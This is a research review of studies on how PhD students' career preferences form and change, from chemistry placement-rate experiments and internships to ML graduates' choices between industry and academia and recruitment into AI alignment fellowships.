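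The cleanest evidence of influence comes from random assignment. In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang studied an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned some students a mentor who was an entrepreneur and others a mentor who was not, so students could not choose mentors who shared their outlook. Students with entrepreneur mentors were more likely to take up entrepreneurial careers, especially if their parents were not entrepreneurs. The result may not carry over to the PhD, since these students had enrolled in a class about entrepreneurship and a mentor has less power over a student than a supervisor does. It also does not show whether the mentors changed students' tastes or introduced them to a career they would always have liked.

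Interest in academic careers falls during the PhD, though it would rise if students took after their supervisors, nearly all of whom chose academia. Either this influence is weak, or many students see how their supervisor lives and decide they want something else. Researchers could find out which by asking students, at several points in the PhD, how much they would like their supervisor's job.

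## Whether information or exposure can change a student's career

If students aim for academia because they overestimate their chances, accurate information should lead some of them to choose other careers. If they choose by taste, information should change little, although trying another kind of work might still teach them what they like. The 2010–2013 panel study found only a weak link between job expectations and interest in academia, but it observed students' beliefs without changing them.

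In a randomised test, sending chemistry students their departments' placement rates made them slightly less confident of getting a faculty job but had no visible effect on how many went on to postdocs. The test could have detected only a large effect on careers, however. Studies of internships report much bigger differences, but the students had volunteered for the internships.

### How optimistic chemistry students are

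The 1,330 chemistry students surveyed in 2017 estimated, on average, that they had a 24% chance of getting a tenure-track job at a research-intensive American university. Historically, about 5% of chemistry PhDs have gotten one.

The students were just as optimistic about everyone else. On average they thought 24.5% of their programme's graduates got such a job, though no programme in the historical data exceeded 10%. Just under 30% of students answered 10% or less, and 45% answered more than 20%. So most seem to have misjudged the job market rather than overrated themselves relative to their classmates.

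The students did overrate their own publishing prospects. *Chasing the academic dream* (Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj, 2022), the published version of the study, compared their predictions with what they later published. According to UMass Amherst, 4.6% of those who thought they had at least a 50% chance of publishing a first-author paper in *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell* during the PhD did so. Nearly half of all students were certain they would publish in one of 11 well-regarded chemistry journals, and about 45% of that group did.

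The 5% figure somewhat understates the chances of a student who tries for a faculty job, because it includes graduates who never wanted one. About a third of chemistry PhDs do the postdoc that such a job requires, and roughly 15% of those who do one get a faculty job. But students' estimates for whole programmes, which should have included the graduates who never tried, were just as high as their estimates for themselves. Some students may have answered 50% because they had no idea.

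Students had few places to look up the true rates. Before the survey, Ganguli and colleagues checked the websites of 56 chemistry departments and found no placement information on 70% of them. Princeton's department was an exception and listed where its graduates had gone.

### The placement-rate experiment

The researchers put departments of similar rank into groups of three and randomly gave each department in a group a different role. In one, every student who had answered the survey received a thank-you email with a link to a website. In another, nobody received the email. In the third, the researchers randomly chose which students received it. The website showed what share of each department's 2008–2010 graduates held a tenure-track post at a research-intensive university by 2015.

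The researchers repeated the survey a year later. The main comparison leaves out the mixed departments and covers 347 students, 316 of whom gave complete enough answers for the regressions. The researchers also searched public sources for the jobs of 455 students who had expected to graduate by 2020, whether or not they had answered the second survey.

| Outcome | Effect of receiving the link | Approximate 95% interval |
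|---|---|---|
| Own chance of a research faculty job | −3.8 points | −7.5 to 0.0 |
| Share of programme's graduates who get one | −0.9 points | −3.8 to +2.1 |
| Attractiveness of the faculty career (1–5) | +0.29 | +0.07 to +0.51 |
| Started a postdoc | +2.5 points | −6.7 to +11.7 |

The 3.8-point estimate is the published one, and the intervals come from the standard errors in the 2021 version of the paper.

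The effect on students' estimates of their own chances is only just statistically significant, and the lack of an effect on their estimates for the programme makes it harder to trust. The website gave placement rates for departments, so students' beliefs about their department should have changed most. The researchers had expected this too, and call the result puzzling. The link may have worked mainly on the students whose beliefs were furthest from the truth. Among the fifth who had been most optimistic about their programme, estimates for it fell by about 11 points, though the difference between this group and the least optimistic fifth was significant only at the 10% level.

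The researchers suggest that students may have rated the faculty career higher because learning how hard the job is to get added to its appeal. Ganguli, Gaule and Vuletic (2018), in *Preferences, Information, and Entry into Academic Careers*, had registered career preferences and actual careers as the main outcomes and beliefs as secondary ones. They registered the study a year after sending the emails but before the follow-up survey was due. Judged by the main outcomes, the experiment's clearest result is that students rated the faculty career higher, the opposite of what a university would expect if it published placement rates to discourage them.

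### How little the null result on jobs rules out

Many students never saw the placement rates. The researchers estimate that at least 35% of those who received the link opened the page, compared with about 1% of the control group. If the link affected only students who opened the page, and exactly 35% did, those students lowered their estimate of their own chances by about 11 points. That would be more than half of the gap between 24% and 5%, so the information itself may have been fairly persuasive.

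Even so, the experiment was far too small to show whether a change in belief of this size affects careers. In the first survey, students who gave a 10-point higher estimate of the share of their programme's graduates who became professors rated their own likelihood of doing a postdoc two points higher. If this link is entirely causal and also holds for beliefs about one's own chances, a 3.8-point fall in those beliefs should reduce the share of students doing postdocs by about 0.8 points. With 455 students, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only changes of about 13 points or more. It would have needed well over 100,000 students to detect a 0.8-point change reliably.

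The simple choice model also predicts a small effect, since a fall from 24% to 20% redirects only students whose minimum odds lie between those two figures. The experiment therefore can't show whether tastes determine careers or whether beliefs matter but changed too little.

Dropout before the second survey weakens the results on beliefs and preferences, though students who received the link were not significantly less likely to answer it. The results on jobs don't depend on that survey.

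Timing matters more, because the researchers could observe first jobs only for students who expected to finish within about three years, and some of these students were months from graduating when they received the email. Students that close to finishing may already have arranged a postdoc, and they are unlikely to cancel it because of information on a web page.

Taking a postdoc is also an imperfect sign of academic ambition. In an interview for NEPM's *'Overly optimistic'* (2022), Ganguli said that a postdoc can help a chemist get a job in industry. Foreign students may choose one because universities face fewer visa restrictions than companies do, and some graduates enjoy the work. A student could therefore give up on becoming a professor and still take a postdoc. Whether students become professors is a better test, but two to four years after the survey it was too early to know.

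### Role models in the 2020 working paper

Exposure appears to have had more effect in an earlier version of the study, a 2020 working paper by Ganguli and colleagues. Some students in the mixed departments received a link to the American Chemical Society's "Chemists in the Real World", a page with photographs and career profiles of chemists, mostly outside academia. Ganguli and colleagues reported that these role models made students less inclined to choose a postdoc over other jobs and made government research more attractive to them, but found no effect on the jobs students had taken two years later.

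The table shows how each group differed from students in departments where nobody received an email. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Group in the 2020 version | Own chance of a faculty job | Attractiveness of the faculty career (1–5) | Likelihood of choosing the postdoc from three jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement link, whole department | −3.1 points* | +0.30* | −0.7 points |
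| Placement link, mixed department | −2.0 points | +0.21 | −1.7 points |
| Role-model link, mixed department | −6.0 points* | +0.13 | −4.3 points* |
| No email, mixed department | −2.7 points | +0.15 | −2.6 points |

The last row shows that students in the mixed departments who received neither link differed from students in the control departments in the same directions as those who received one. They may have heard about the links from classmates. But the control departments may also have changed in unusual ways that year by chance, and if so, the table overstates the effects of both links.

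Comparing students within the mixed departments avoids the second problem. There, the likelihood of choosing a postdoc fell by only 1.7 points more among students who were sent the role-model link than among those who were sent no email. Just over 150 students in these departments, split across three groups, answered the second survey, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

By 2021, the researchers had dropped the role-model arm from their analysis and were describing it as a pilot for another study. The published abstract reports only the effects of the placement rates. The role-model result is a reason to run a larger trial, but it is weak evidence that reading about other careers changes what students want. The researchers suggest that personal testimonials might work better than abstract numbers.

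### Internships and career programmes

An internship gives students far more exposure than a web page. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill began offering internships to biomedical PhD students and postdocs in 2015, with a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. Interns spend 160 hours with a host organisation, such as a drug company, startup or college, either full-time for four weeks or part-time over two to three months. The university keeps paying them during the internship.

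*Development and assessment of a sustainable PhD internship program* (Brandt, Whittington and colleagues, 2025) compared the first jobs of PhD graduates who had done an internship with those of graduates from the same years who had not.

| After the PhD | Interns (107) | Non-interns (499) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued to a postdoc | 36% | 57% |
| First job in academia | 28% | 54% |
| First job in the for-profit sector | 63% | 31% |
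| First job mainly in research | 61% | 76% |

These differences are large, but the students were not randomly assigned to internships. They applied, needed written support from their supervisor, and were selected partly on the quality of their application and on how much they had already explored careers. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that interns were less likely to want a tenure-track job to begin with. Many of them would presumably have gone into industry anyway.

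The researchers also checked whether students' first jobs matched the career interests they had stated earlier (for interns, before the internship). Interns had about three times the odds of a match, after the researchers adjusted for how many interests each person had listed and whether they were a student or a postdoc. Among PhD students alone, 39% of interns and 23% of non-interns had a match, so interns were about 1.7 times as likely to have one.

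Since the interns had stated these interests beforehand, a match means they carried out an existing plan. An internship that changed a student's mind would count as a failure on this measure. The result suggests that internships help students get into careers they already like, perhaps by giving them contacts and experience. Seventy-three percent of hosts said they were highly likely to offer their intern a job after the training ended.

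The timing of students' answers may also explain part of the result. Interns could state their interests shortly before the internship, usually in the last year or two of the PhD, while non-interns did so in a survey on entering the university's career programme. A stated interest is more likely to match a first job when less time passes between them. Brandt and colleagues use this to explain why postdocs had almost six times students' odds of a match.

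Before the internship, 48% of interns said they understood the benefits and challenges of a career in the field they tried, and afterwards 97% did. They also took no longer to graduate than other students and published about as much, so the internships seem to take little time away from research. Where a programme has more good applicants than places, the university could easily run a fairer test of how internships affect careers. It could choose among the applicants by lottery and compare the winners' jobs with the losers'.

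The North Carolina grant was part of a national programme, Broadening Experiences in Scientific Training (BEST), which funded 17 institutions to prepare biomedical trainees for a wider range of careers. The institutions offered workshops, career panels and site visits as well as internships. According to NIH Common Fund's *Science Highlights*, the national evaluation examined whether trainees felt confident and informed enough to make career decisions, whether the activities lengthened training, and whether institutions could keep them going.

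Early results showed high participation and no increase in training time. Most trainees knew about careers outside academia, and graduate students considered research in industry more strongly than any other path. But the evaluation tracked which activities trainees took part in and did not assign trainees to them at random, so participants may have come because they were already interested in industry.

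Researchers at Michigan State University interviewed 17 BEST trainees who had completed internships. The trainees said they could define their career preferences better afterwards, and some had ruled out careers they had considered. These accounts are closer to evidence of a change in preference than anything in the North Carolina job figures, but they come from a few volunteers describing their own experience, with no comparison group.

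The strongest evidence that exposure can change careers comes from the entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned mentors. None of the internship studies has as strong a design.

### Coaching students to stay in academia

One randomised trial tested whether career coaching could keep biomedical PhD students interested in academic careers. The coaches were senior scientists from other universities who had no stake in the students' research. Each coach worked with a group of ten students, who met in person once a year and online in between. The aim was to increase the number of women and minority scientists who become professors.

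Williams, Thakore and McGee, in *Coaching to Augment Mentoring to Achieve Faculty Diversity*, report results from the first year of coaching for PhD students who were within about 18 months of finishing and had said they were interested in an academic career. Students rated how desirable and how achievable such a career was on a scale from 1 to 10. Desirability fell from 7.0 to 6.4 among coached students and from 7.8 to 6.0 in the control group. Achievability rose from 5.8 to 6.4 among coached students but fell from 6.6 to 5.8 in the control group.

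Both differences between the groups were statistically significant, but they were due in large part to the groups' different starting ratings. The average desirability rating among men in the control group fell from 8.6 to 5.4, while coached men started at 6.7. Unusually high ratings tend to fall with or without treatment. Among women, who started at almost the same level in both groups, desirability fell by 0.6 points with coaching and 0.9 without. At the end of the year, the overall gap between coached students and controls was only 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of 36.

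The allocation was not fully random either. Too few minority students applied to fill both groups, so the researchers filled the coached group first. As a result, 56% of the controls were white, compared with 23% of the coached students. Of the 121 students in the trial, 72 answered both surveys. Coaching may have made students more confident, but these results are weak evidence that it changed what they wanted.

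They also came too early to show what jobs the students took. Northwestern University's *growing diversity in doctoral programs* (2015) said the researchers would keep following the students to see whether more of the coached ones became professors. Jones and colleagues report that at least 23 trial participants have since obtained research faculty posts, but they used the trial's interviews to trace how careers develop, not to compare coached students with controls.

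### When to intervene

Information has the most room to correct students' expectations about faculty jobs in the first two years of the PhD. In the 2017 chemistry survey, first-year students rated their chance of a faculty job about 10 points higher than students in their fourth year or beyond did, and second-years rated theirs about 7 points higher. Third-years were no more optimistic than later students. This cross-sectional pattern could partly reflect optimistic students dropping out, but it suggests that most of the learning happens before the third year.

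Students early in their PhD also have more decisions left to make. A first-year who learns the placement rates, or discovers an interest in industry, can still choose a different laboratory, supervisor or research topic. By the last year, the main choice left is which jobs to apply for. Ganguli and colleagues give this as one possible reason why the information they provided had no visible effect on careers, and suggest studying how prospective students respond.

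Some of the future professors whom Jones and colleagues interviewed changed their intentions during the postdoc. Six of the 40 had viewed academia negatively for a long time, usually because of pay, insecurity or work-life balance rather than a dislike of research. An intervention near the end of the PhD may therefore not be too late, particularly for students who like research but object to the conditions.

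The coaching trial is the only one of these studies that randomised students before they began the PhD. Thakore, Naffziger-Hirsch and colleagues (2014, *The Academy for Future Science Faculty*) recruited incoming students in April 2011, when applicants were making their final choice of programme, and assigned 100 to coaching and 104 to a control group. The coached students first met that July. Much of that meeting prepared them for their first year, but it also covered in detail how people reach a faculty post.

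The trial admitted only students who already wanted to be academics, and the coaches encouraged them to continue. It can therefore test whether early support keeps such students pursuing academic careers, but not whether early contact with industry would lead them to change their plans, or whether seeing accurate placement rates would stop some people from enrolling.

Williams and colleagues left the early group's results for future reports, so their findings cannot show whether coaching works better at the start of the PhD than at the end. The early group's students enrolled 15 years ago, and most should now have finished both the PhD and any postdoc. Comparing the jobs of those who had a coach with those of students who did not would directly test early intervention.

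## Whether the findings hold for machine learning students

Nobody has shown that machine learning students lose interest in academic careers as natural science students do. The best panel data cover only 87 computer science students and predate the boom in AI hiring. Differences in jobs and pay between the fields suggest that machine learning students' career choices depend more on their own preferences, and less on the scarcity of faculty posts, than those of natural science students. It is unknown whether doctoral training changes those preferences.

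### The computer science students in the panel

*The declining interest in an academic career* (Roach and Sauermann, 2017) found only a small fall in interest among the 87 computer science students in the 2010–2013 panel. The share interested in academic research fell from 80% to 73%, as about 13 students lost interest and 7 gained it.

If students were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 26% of the time (exact two-sided p = 0.26), so chance could easily have produced the fall. The true net change could be anything from a drop of about 17 percentage points to a rise of about 3.

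Among students who started out interested, about 19% of the computer scientists lost interest, compared with 32% of those in the other four fields combined. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But with five fields to compare, one will often look unusual, so this is weak evidence that computer scientists are less likely to lose interest.

Even a clear result would be hard to apply today. Most of the competition for AI researchers came after the panel, because the deep learning boom was set off by AlexNet, a neural network that won a major image-recognition contest only in 2012. The published figures don't separate machine learning from the rest of computer science. The panel had too few computer scientists for a separate regression, so it cannot show why the 13 lost interest. The larger 2010 survey by Sauermann and Roach included no computer scientists.

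By 2015, computing students as a group were more interested in industry research than in a professorship. For CRA's *Ph.D. Students' Interest in Computing Career Options* (2016), 1,335 doctoral students rated their interest in computing careers. Industry research ranked first, followed by a tenure-track post at a research university, research in a government laboratory and entrepreneurship. At least 43% of the students were in their first two years, so the appeal of industry probably did not come only from long experience of academia. The ranking is compatible with the panel, in which students rated each career separately.

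### What AI graduates wanted in 2019

The most detailed evidence on AI specialists comes from *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020), a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It covered people who had written AI-related dissertations at 20 top American universities, mostly between 2014 and 2018. CSET emailed 2,325 graduates between November 2019 and January 2020, and 254 (11%) completed the survey.

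Looking back, 80% said that US academia was among the careers that interested them most when they started the PhD, and 60% said the same of the US private sector. They could choose up to three careers, and at least 40% must have chosen both. Many future AI researchers therefore seem to have started the PhD open to either sector, though their later jobs may have affected what they remembered.

The survey also covered the jobs they would consider next. To compare sectors, each person rated typical jobs in two sectors chosen at random.

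| Sector | Likely to consider a job there | What made a typical job most attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 75% | Colleagues, technical challenges, pursuing research interests |
| Large company | 68% | Pay, access to computing power and data |
| Small company | 44% | Opportunities for growth |
| Non-profit | 34% | Social impact |
| Government | 31% | Social impact |

Between 64% and 70% of graduates called each of four factors extremely important in a job: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, pursuing their own research interests, and interesting technical challenges. About half said the same of salary, location and social impact. These answers resemble the taste for science found in other fields, but they don't measure how much pay a graduate would give up for any of these factors.

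Access to computing power and data ranked near the bottom. That may no longer be true, because the survey predates the boom in large language models. Graduates may now need far more computing power to pursue their own research interests.

Recruiters had contacted most graduates about a job in a company or at a university, but fewer than one in five about a non-profit or government job. Graduates were also least likely to consider working in those two sectors. Recruiting may have made jobs more appealing, or non-profits and government may have recruited less because they had fewer jobs to fill.

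Academics were over-represented in the survey, at 54% of respondents. An earlier CSET study of CVs found only 34% of such graduates in academia and 60% in the private sector. Since people tended to favour the sector they already worked in, the survey probably overstates the appeal of academia. For example, if 90% of the academics and 57% of everyone else would consider an academic job, the overall figure would be the 75% that the survey found. If academics had made up only 34% of respondents, it would be about 68%, the same as for large companies.

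### International students

Most new computer science doctoral students in North America come from abroad, so foreign students' preferences matter more in this field than they did in the panel. CRA counted at least 64% of new students in 2025 as international and did not know the residency of another 8%. Only 26% of students in the panel were foreign, and they were less likely than US citizens to lose interest in academic research. If that difference also held in machine learning, about 20% of students in a group with today's share of international students would lose interest, compared with 25% in the panel.

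Fry and Glennon found in *Immigrant scientist career choices and the shape of science* that immigrants with AI PhDs were more likely than other AI PhD graduates to start their careers in industry. They analysed CSET's career histories of 1,769 people who graduated from top American programmes between 2014 and 2018, and counted those with an undergraduate degree from outside the US as immigrants. The difference remained after they accounted for publications, university, department and year of graduation.

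Visa rules should have pushed immigrants toward universities, because the US caps skilled-worker visas for companies but not for universities. Fry and Glennon therefore see the pattern as suggestive evidence that immigrants choose industry. They also cite 2015 federal survey data in which immigrants valued salary and career advancement more than other graduates did, and independence less.

In Aiken and colleagues' survey, 61% of international graduates working in the United States named salary and benefits among the main considerations in choosing their first job, compared with 41% of US citizens. Forty-four percent of the international graduates named immigration concerns, which no US citizen did. US citizens more often mentioned social impact and being near family and friends. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how important they thought salary was to an attractive job in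 general. International graduates may therefore have given pay more weight because of their circumstances at graduation rather than a lasting preference for higher pay.

None of this contradicts the panel, which measured interest in academic careers and not the jobs people took.

### Where new computing PhDs go

Most new computing PhDs whose outcomes are known take jobs in industry. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers doctoral departments of computer science, computer engineering and information in the United States and Canada. American departments in the survey reported 2,093 new PhDs and knew what 1,515 of them went on to do. Of these, 61.7% went into industry, 32.2% into academia and 2.9% into government. Because the outcomes of the other 578 are unknown, industry's true share could be from 45% to 72%.

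Industry's share has shown no clear trend recently. Among 63 departments that reported every year, it fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% to 33.1% between 2024 and 2025. Students' preferences are unlikely to have changed that much between graduating classes, so most of the movement probably came from changes in hiring or in which graduates the departments could trace.

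In the same departments, the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025. Applications rose between 2022 and 2025, by 88% from abroad and 44% domestically, so the smaller intake does not show that fewer people want the degree. Some of the increase may come from people applying to more departments. The number of doctorates awarded rose by 16% in 2025 to a record, because these students had enrolled several years earlier. The smaller intake will not reduce the number of graduates until around the early 2030s.

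### A faculty job without a postdoc

A computing student who tries for a faculty job usually risks less than a chemist does. Of the new PhDs in computer and information sciences who reported their plans in 2023, 16% had a postdoc lined up, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). In the chemistry study, 34% of graduates started one. The report's figures also imply that about 9% of the computing graduates were going straight into a tenure-track post, including posts at teaching colleges, while chemistry graduates almost never do so.

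In the simple choice model, trying for a faculty job makes sense only if the chance of getting one exceeds (wI − f)/(wA + v − f). If trying doesn't require years of low pay as a postdoc, the fallback f is close to industry pay wI, so the minimum chance is lower. The table uses the same invented values as before, 100 for academic pay wA and 120 for v, in thousands of dollars a year.

| Case (invented numbers) | Industry pay, wI | Fallback, f | Minimum chance of a faculty job |
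|---|---|---|---|
| Long postdoc | 160 | 120 | 40% |
| No postdoc | 160 | 150 | 14% |
| No postdoc, higher industry pay | 200 | 190 | 33% |
| No postdoc, much higher industry pay | 250 | 240 | No chance is high enough |

If postdocs were the only difference between machine learning and chemistry, scarce academic jobs should put off fewer machine learning students than chemistry students. A student can apply to universities and companies in the same year and take the company job if no university makes an offer. Professors can also move to industry later. In 2021, 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 did so, up from 4.4% in 2010.

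Faculty jobs may also be less scarce. Computing departments could not fill all their openings in 2025, and those that responded to the CRA survey expected to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors the following year. But the National Academies found that unmet demand was mostly at teaching-focused universities. Leading research universities could largely find the people they needed, so a student who wants a research professorship still faces competition.

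Scarce research funding may also be less of a deterrent to academic careers in machine learning. In June 2025, Sternlicht reported in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* that federal cuts might matter less for AI research, partly because companies fund some of it. But companies tend to fund topics that interest them, so students might still struggle to get money for other research.

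### The pay gap

The last two rows of the table show that high industry pay can cancel out the advantage of skipping a postdoc. In the last row, industry pay exceeds the full value of the faculty job. The sorting view depends on cases like this, which are probably more common in machine learning than in the natural sciences.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. The table gives their average earnings in 2015 dollars.

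| Group and period | Industry | Academia | Academic pay lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 2001–2010 | $120,000 | $99,000 | 18% |
| Men, 2011–2021 | $158,000 | $93,000 | 41% |
| Women, 2001–2010 | $88,000 | $79,000 | 10% |
| Women, 2011–2021 | $113,000 | $77,000 | 32% |

The pay gap is far larger among the highest earners. In 2021, the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned at least $1.9 million a year, compared with $392,000 in academia. That gap of about $1.5 million was five times as large as in 2001. Among scientists in all fields, the gap grew by only 75%.

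These figures partly depend on who counts as an academic. The sample includes anyone who has published a paper and whose main job is at a university, so it contains PhD students and adjunct teachers as well as professors. Akcigit and colleagues think that growing numbers of PhD students and adjuncts helped lower average academic pay.

Akcigit and colleagues avoided some of this problem by comparing AI researchers who left academia for industry with others of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Three years after the move, the earnings of those who went into industry had risen 63% relative to the earnings of the others. Among scientists in all fields, the relative rise was 23%. Some of the AI researchers were probably new PhDs taking a first job, so the comparison may be close to the choice a graduating student faces.

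The pay gap is smaller for a typical computing PhD. Median pay for new PhDs in computing research in 2023 was $170,000 in industry and $110,000 in academia, according to the National Academies. A student with a guaranteed faculty job would have to value academic work at more than $60,000 a year to choose it. But the academic figure covers nine months. A professor who earned summer pay at the same rate would make about $147,000, reducing the gap to $23,000.

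Top pay has probably risen since these data were collected. The chair of computer science at the University of Chicago told Sternlicht about a student with no professional experience who left the PhD for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The National Academies regard industry salaries of $500,000 or more as outliers, so such offers are not typical of what most graduates can expect.

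Higher pay in industry doesn't necessarily make a faculty career less attractive in itself. A study that followed machine learning students over time might therefore find that their ratings of a faculty career held steady while more and more of them planned to go into industry.

### Research and computing power in companies

In the natural sciences panel, losing interest in basic research was the strongest predictor of losing interest in a faculty career. The link should be weaker in machine learning, because graduates can also do basic research at some companies. Google researchers, for example, published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. The link may also have been weaker among the panel's engineering students. A one-point rise in interest in basic research multiplied the odds of a more favourable change in the faculty rating by 1.75 in engineering,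 compared with 3.19 in physics, but the samples were small and the difference could be due to chance.

Basic research in companies lowers v, the extra value of academic work over industry work, for students who mainly want interesting problems, so more of them will choose the higher pay. This strengthens the sorting view. But basic research in companies also complicates that view, because someone who cares deeply about fundamental questions may still prefer a company. Going into industry is therefore a poor sign of a weak taste for science.

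Students who care about publishing still have a reason to prefer academia. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved to industry with those who moved between universities. Three years after the move, the researchers in industry published about 65% fewer papers a year, relative to the other group, and their patents rose more than sixfold. Companies employed 68% of AI researchers in 2019, but by about 2020 they produced only 32% of AI papers. Companies may restrict publishing, or researchers may publish less because their new employers reward other work.

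Computing power is another reason to choose industry. A student who wants to study the largest models may need hardware that a university cannot afford. In Agarwal and Ohyama's model, the most able scientists end up in the best-equipped laboratories. Many of the most able machine learning researchers would then go to companies, even if they had a strong taste for academic life.

Moves out of academia are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. The yearly share of young AI academics moving to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% in 2017 to 3.8% in 2021, while the share moving to other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues point to the large firms' data and infrastructure. But these firms can also pay more, and the employment records don't show which attracted people.

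Machine learning students who learn only during the PhD that universities lack hardware may lose interest in a faculty career even though what they want from a job hasn't changed. The same can happen to natural scientists when they find that professors spend much of their time on grant applications.

### Why destinations do not reveal preferences

About 70% of new AI PhDs took private-sector jobs in 2023, compared with 20% two decades earlier, according to figures that Sternlicht attributes to MIT. Higher industry pay could have caused this increase even if AI students were as interested in academic work as before.

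The people who enrol may also have changed. When companies pay well for researchers with doctorates, a PhD becomes worthwhile for people who never wanted to be professors. More graduates would then go into industry even if no student changed their mind.

It is hard to infer women's career preferences from where they work in AI. Between the early 2000s and about 2020, women's share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% in academia but only from 19% to 23% in industry. Women in AI may prefer academia more than men do, although women in the panel were less interested in it than men were. They may also expect less from industry. The survey in *Why do women pursue a PhD in Computer Science?* (2025) found that female students were less inclined than male students to think industry offered better job opportunities and more flexible careers than academia.

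The National Academies conclude that the effect of rising industry pay on computing PhDs' career preferences "remains unclear". We found no survey from 2025 or 2026 that asks AI doctoral students how attractive they find academic and industry careers. The most recent direct evidence on AI specialists is therefore CSET's survey, which is about seven years old and covered people who had already graduated.

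A new panel would have to keep following students who quit. If companies hire students before they finish, as in the Chicago case, a survey of those who remain will miss some of the people most attracted to industry and understate any loss of interest in academia. It would also help to ask how AI is affecting students' plans. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) surveyed more than 260 mathematicians, with separate questions about whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics and whether AI would make a tenure-track job harder to get.

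CRA could build such a panel on its Data Buddies Survey, which reached 4,754 graduate students in computing between October 2024 and January 2025 and has recruited groups of students for yearly follow-ups since 2014. CRA's report on the 2024 survey describes the students' backgrounds but not the careers they want.

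## Recruiting machine learning students into alignment work

Organisations that want more machine learning PhDs in alignment research differ on when to approach them. Some fund the PhD itself, so that a student can choose an alignment topic at the start. Others offer a few months of paid research to people further along in their training. Employers can also create jobs that suit students' existing preferences instead of trying to change them, which is roughly what Roach and Sauermann advise companies to do.

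The evidence on career preferences is more useful for deciding which jobs to offer than for predicting who will take up alignment, because professors and company researchers can both work on alignment or on something else. The 2010–2013 panel measured interest in careers and in broad kinds of work, such as basic research, but not in alignment. A student who loses interest in academia may be more open to alignment work, less open, or no different.

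### Approaching students early

First-year PhD students can still choose a supervisor and a thesis topic, so an offer at that stage can redirect the whole PhD. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, first aimed its PhD fellowship at this group. The first round was only for people starting a PhD in 2022, according to the *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) from CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley. Short-listed applicants could have their application fees paid at up to five universities and attend a session about places in academia where they could work. The fellowship could therefore influence their choice of university as well as what they studied.

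Gleave's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* makes a different case for the early years, treating the PhD as training for recruits who already want to work on AI safety. Gleave thinks the field is short of research leads, who must be able to develop and judge research ideas, and that independent research and engineering jobs usually teach these skills much less well than a PhD does.

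Most new PhD students want academic careers, and they can join a university alignment group without giving that up. In Cornell University's *One-third of PhDs lose interest in academic careers* (2017), Roach explains that most students did research as undergraduates and see academia as the default path. A talk about jobs at AI companies would probably draw fewer of them, because students who enrol hoping to become professors have little reason to look at other careers straight away.

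But if a funder backed 100 first-year students who all found a faculty career attractive, and their preferences changed as the panel's did, about 31 would no longer find it attractive three years later. The funder could not have identified them in advance, because they looked much like the others at the start. They might still want to do alignment research elsewhere, so an early programme loses less if it also prepares students for jobs outside universities.

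It is also unclear whether an early offer makes anyone more interested in alignment. The closest randomised experiments concerned other careers. Giving chemistry students a link to placement rates had no visible effect on the jobs they took, but having an entrepreneur as a mentor drew students into entrepreneurship. A term in an alignment group is more like having a mentor than being given a link, so it seems more likely to draw students into alignment work.

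### Approaching them late

By the fourth or fifth year, students know more about what they like, and a recruiter can ask them. By then, 40% of the students in the panel were not interested in a faculty research career. But some machine learning students will already have left for a company.

The case for waiting depends on whether people can pick up alignment research quickly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship that does not require a PhD, earlier machine learning experience or published papers. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. This weakens the argument that students must choose an alignment topic in their first year. But the fellows were a selected group, and they chose from projects that Anthropic's researchers had proposed. Research leads need to think of projects themselves,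 which is a different skill from finishing one that someone else proposed.

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a larger research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. It now runs three cohorts a year and is open to people at various career stages.

Recruiters who wait have to compete with industry pay. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year, more than the $170,000 median for new computing PhDs in industry research in 2023. MATS pays $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, plus housing and meals. A student with a company offer might accept the MATS stipend for three months, but not as a long-term salary.

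Visas are another obstacle. Anthropic cannot currently sponsor them for its fellows, who must have or obtain their own permission to work full-time in the US, the UK or Canada. Most new computer science doctoral students in North America come from abroad. Some can get temporary work permission through their university, but a programme with this rule will miss other good candidates.

Anthropic also recruits people much later in their careers than the PhD. Its Residency pays professors, founders and senior engineers the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for six weeks to six months, and does not require a background in machine learning. The company reasons that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more as models improve. If senior people from other fields can move into alignment this way, recruiters can still reach people after the PhD.

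### Creating jobs that suit each group

Roach and Sauermann conclude from the panel that firms should not try to attract PhDs by imitating universities. Firms should recognise that many people leaving academia care less about basic research and coming up with their own projects, and more about commercialising new technology. This advice comes from Cornell's press release, not from the published paper, and it concerns technology firms in general.

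This advice is good for hiring people who have lost interest in academia, but they are only some of the people a firm can hire. Suppose 100 students finish the PhD with the panel's preferences, so that 60 still find a faculty research career attractive and 40 do not. If one in three of the 60 gets a faculty post, which is about what such students expected, the remaining 40 of that group have to work elsewhere. Together with the 40 who did not find a faculty career attractive, they make up the 80 people available to other employers, so half of those 80 would have liked an academic job. The share is higher where faculty posts are scarcer.

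Many of the students who lost interest in academia still liked basic research or wanted to choose their own projects, so an employer that gave them no freedom would put them off too. Employers would do better to offer more than one kind of post and say in the advertisement who chooses the projects.

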